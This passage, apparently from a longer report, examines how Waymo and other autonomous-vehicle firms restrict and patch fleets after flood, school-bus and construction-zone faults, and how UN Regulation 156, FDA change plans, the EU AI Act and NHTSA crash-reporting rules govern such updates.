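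A restriction works only if the company can tell in time where the danger is. On 20 May 2026, a month after Waymo restricted driving near possible floods, a sudden storm hit Atlanta and an empty Waymo car got stuck in floodwater. Waymo said this happened before any official flood alert and before the company's own triggers took effect, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*.

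Another car took a passenger into water three times on one trip, and remote staff had to reverse it out twice, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026). Waymo did not tell the newspaper how a car would respond to a flood caused by something other than weather, such as a burst water main. Weather alerts would not help in such a flood, so the car needs to recognise the water and stop.

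Waymo then restricted service more broadly, suspending it in six cities, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026). In November it also paused its Bay Area service because of heavy rain and flooding, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026). NHTSA's letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), requires Waymo to file an amended report describing the permanent remedy.

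Freeways are easier to exclude because their locations are fixed on a map. School-bus hours are also predictable, and on 20 November 2025 the Austin district asked Waymo to stop operating while children were getting on and off buses. Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked on NHTSA's behalf whether Waymo would comply. The district says Waymo refused. Waymo would have lost some business during a temporary pause, but the pause would have protected children while the company checked whether the update worked.

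The construction-zone recall shows the danger of lifting a restriction too early. Waymo began resuming freeway driving on 25 June. On 5 November, three of its cars entered a construction zone, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic, according to Kelety's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). These incidents led California's Department of Motor Vehicles to ban Waymo from freeways until it demonstrates effective corrections, CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) reports. Waymo also stopped its freeway service in other states, and on 19 November it filed another recall over closed freeway lanes. It was still working on the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*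 (2026).

The braking team has fewer ways to restrict its car, because customers own the cars and will keep driving them. If an update made the camera constantly detect pedestrians who weren't there, the company could disable camera-triggered braking. The radar would then work alone and, at the illustrative rate used earlier, miss 1 pedestrian in 100. Lowering the camera's braking limit further might therefore be safer than stopping the camera from triggering the brakes at all.

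### One fault across a whole fleet

Robotaxis that share software and maps are much more likely than human drivers to repeat each other's mistakes, as the seven cars in the Bay Area did on 18 May. Something outside the cars can also make several fail at once. In 2025, a power outage in San Francisco made Waymo cars stop in the middle of streets. In April 2026, a system malfunction stopped more than 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu in traffic in Wuhan, according to The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026).

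A hundred cars that stop at once can block ambulances across a city, while the same number of stops spread over different days would only be a nuisance. The number of failures per mile is the same in both cases, so the company has to count how many cars fail together and make sure it has enough staff to move them. It should also test what happens when every car needs remote help at the same time.

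Shared software also lets a company correct faults faster. Waymo installed its school-bus update on 3,067 cars in 12 days, and its first flood restriction reached 3,791 cars on the day of the incident. But the August release had spread the school-bus fault in the same way. A company can reduce the risk of spreading a new fault by leaving some cars on the old version for a while, although those cars keep any faults that the new version corrects. For an urgent correction, it may have to shorten the staged release and watch the fleet more closely.

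### Rules for changing a system

UN Regulation 156 covers software updates for vehicles. In the EU it has applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. The manufacturer needs a certificate for its update process, and the certificate is valid for up to three years. The manufacturer must record software versions, protect updates against tampering, and check before each release whether the update affects anything the authorities have approved. For example, if an update changes the car's approved braking performance, the manufacturer has to go back to the approval authority.

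The regulation also requires a car to return to its previous software version or enter a safe state if an installation fails. This requirement doesn't cover an update that installs correctly but contains a worse network. Manufacturers must have suitable processes for testing software, but the regulation sets no minimum test result for a retrained network. The United States does not apply UN vehicle regulations, and manufacturers there generally don't need approval before sending an update.

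The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes to medical devices in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Congress created this option in 2022. The FDA published final guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. A plan describes the intended changes, sets out a protocol for making and testing them, and assesses their benefits and risks.

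Suppose a company sells a network that finds tumours in X-rays and expects hospitals to buy new scanners. Its plan could allow it to retrain the network on images from those scanners and release the new version without another application, provided that version still detects at least 90% of tumours in a separate test set and does no worse for any listed group of patients. Changing the network to detect a different disease would normally require a new application.

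The EU AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that keep learning after release. Changes don't count as substantial modifications if the developer specified them in advance and they were part of the original assessment. Such plans suit changes a company can foresee, such as a new scanner, but help less with an unexpected fault like the one around school buses, because nobody could have planned the correction.

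Authorities can also restrict driverless vehicles quickly. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, local emergency officials can declare a temporary zone that these vehicles must leave and may not enter. This helps once officials know about a fire or flood, but vehicles that reach it before then get no warning.

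### Crash reports and what they leave out

NHTSA's Standing General Order, first issued in 2021, requires companies to report certain crashes of driverless systems and of driver assistance systems that control both steering and speed. Under the amendment that took effect in June 2025, companies have five days to report the most serious crashes, such as those in which someone dies or goes to hospital. They report less serious crashes of driverless systems monthly if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. A crash involving driver assistance counts if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash.

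The order has large gaps. It covers only crashes, so a company doesn't have to report a car that passes a school bus or enters a construction zone without hitting anything. NHTSA opened its school-bus investigation after a media report, according to its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). The 2025 amendment also removed the duty to report driver-assistance crashes in which a car needed towing but nobody was hurt and no airbag deployed. Companies don't have to report total mileage, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. They can also ask NHTSA to keep the description of a crash and the software version confidential, which makes it hard for outsiders to link crashes to an update.

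Reports can also be late or incomplete. In August 2025, NHTSA began examining why Tesla had reported many crashes months after they happened. Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection. In October 2023, a car in San Francisco threw a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, owned by General Motors. The robotaxi struck her, then dragged her about 6 metres while pulling over. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA and later paid a $1.5 million penalty.

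The order would not cover the hypothetical braking car, because the car neither drives itself nor controls steering. If it hit a pedestrian, the order would not require the company to report the crash. The company would still have to file a recall if it found a safety defect, but whether it found one would depend largely on what its cars had recorded.
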